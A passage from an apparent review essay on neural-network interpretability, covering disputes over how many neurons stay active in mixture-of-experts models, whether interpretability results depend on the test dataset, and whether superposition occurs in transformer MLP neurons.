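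The number of active neurons is also in dispute. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations in a mixture-of-experts model, and loss rose only 2.9%. But inneratom-ai points out that they left on a shared expert that runs on every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm sorted the tokens as when the router did, so much of the apparent selectivity came from dividing up the text. Herbst and colleagues' comparison had the same weakness.

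In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire researchers used, because an explanation is most useful when it predicts behaviour in new situations. Testingthewaters proposes tests on nonsense, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards. A neuron with one clear function in ordinary text might behave differently on these. This concern also applies to constrained models, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested their descriptions of single weights only on familiar kinds of text.

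Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. Superposition in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons while the channels that connect them remain hard to read. Gao and colleagues' constraint applies to those channels too, because each neuron can read from and write to only a few of them.
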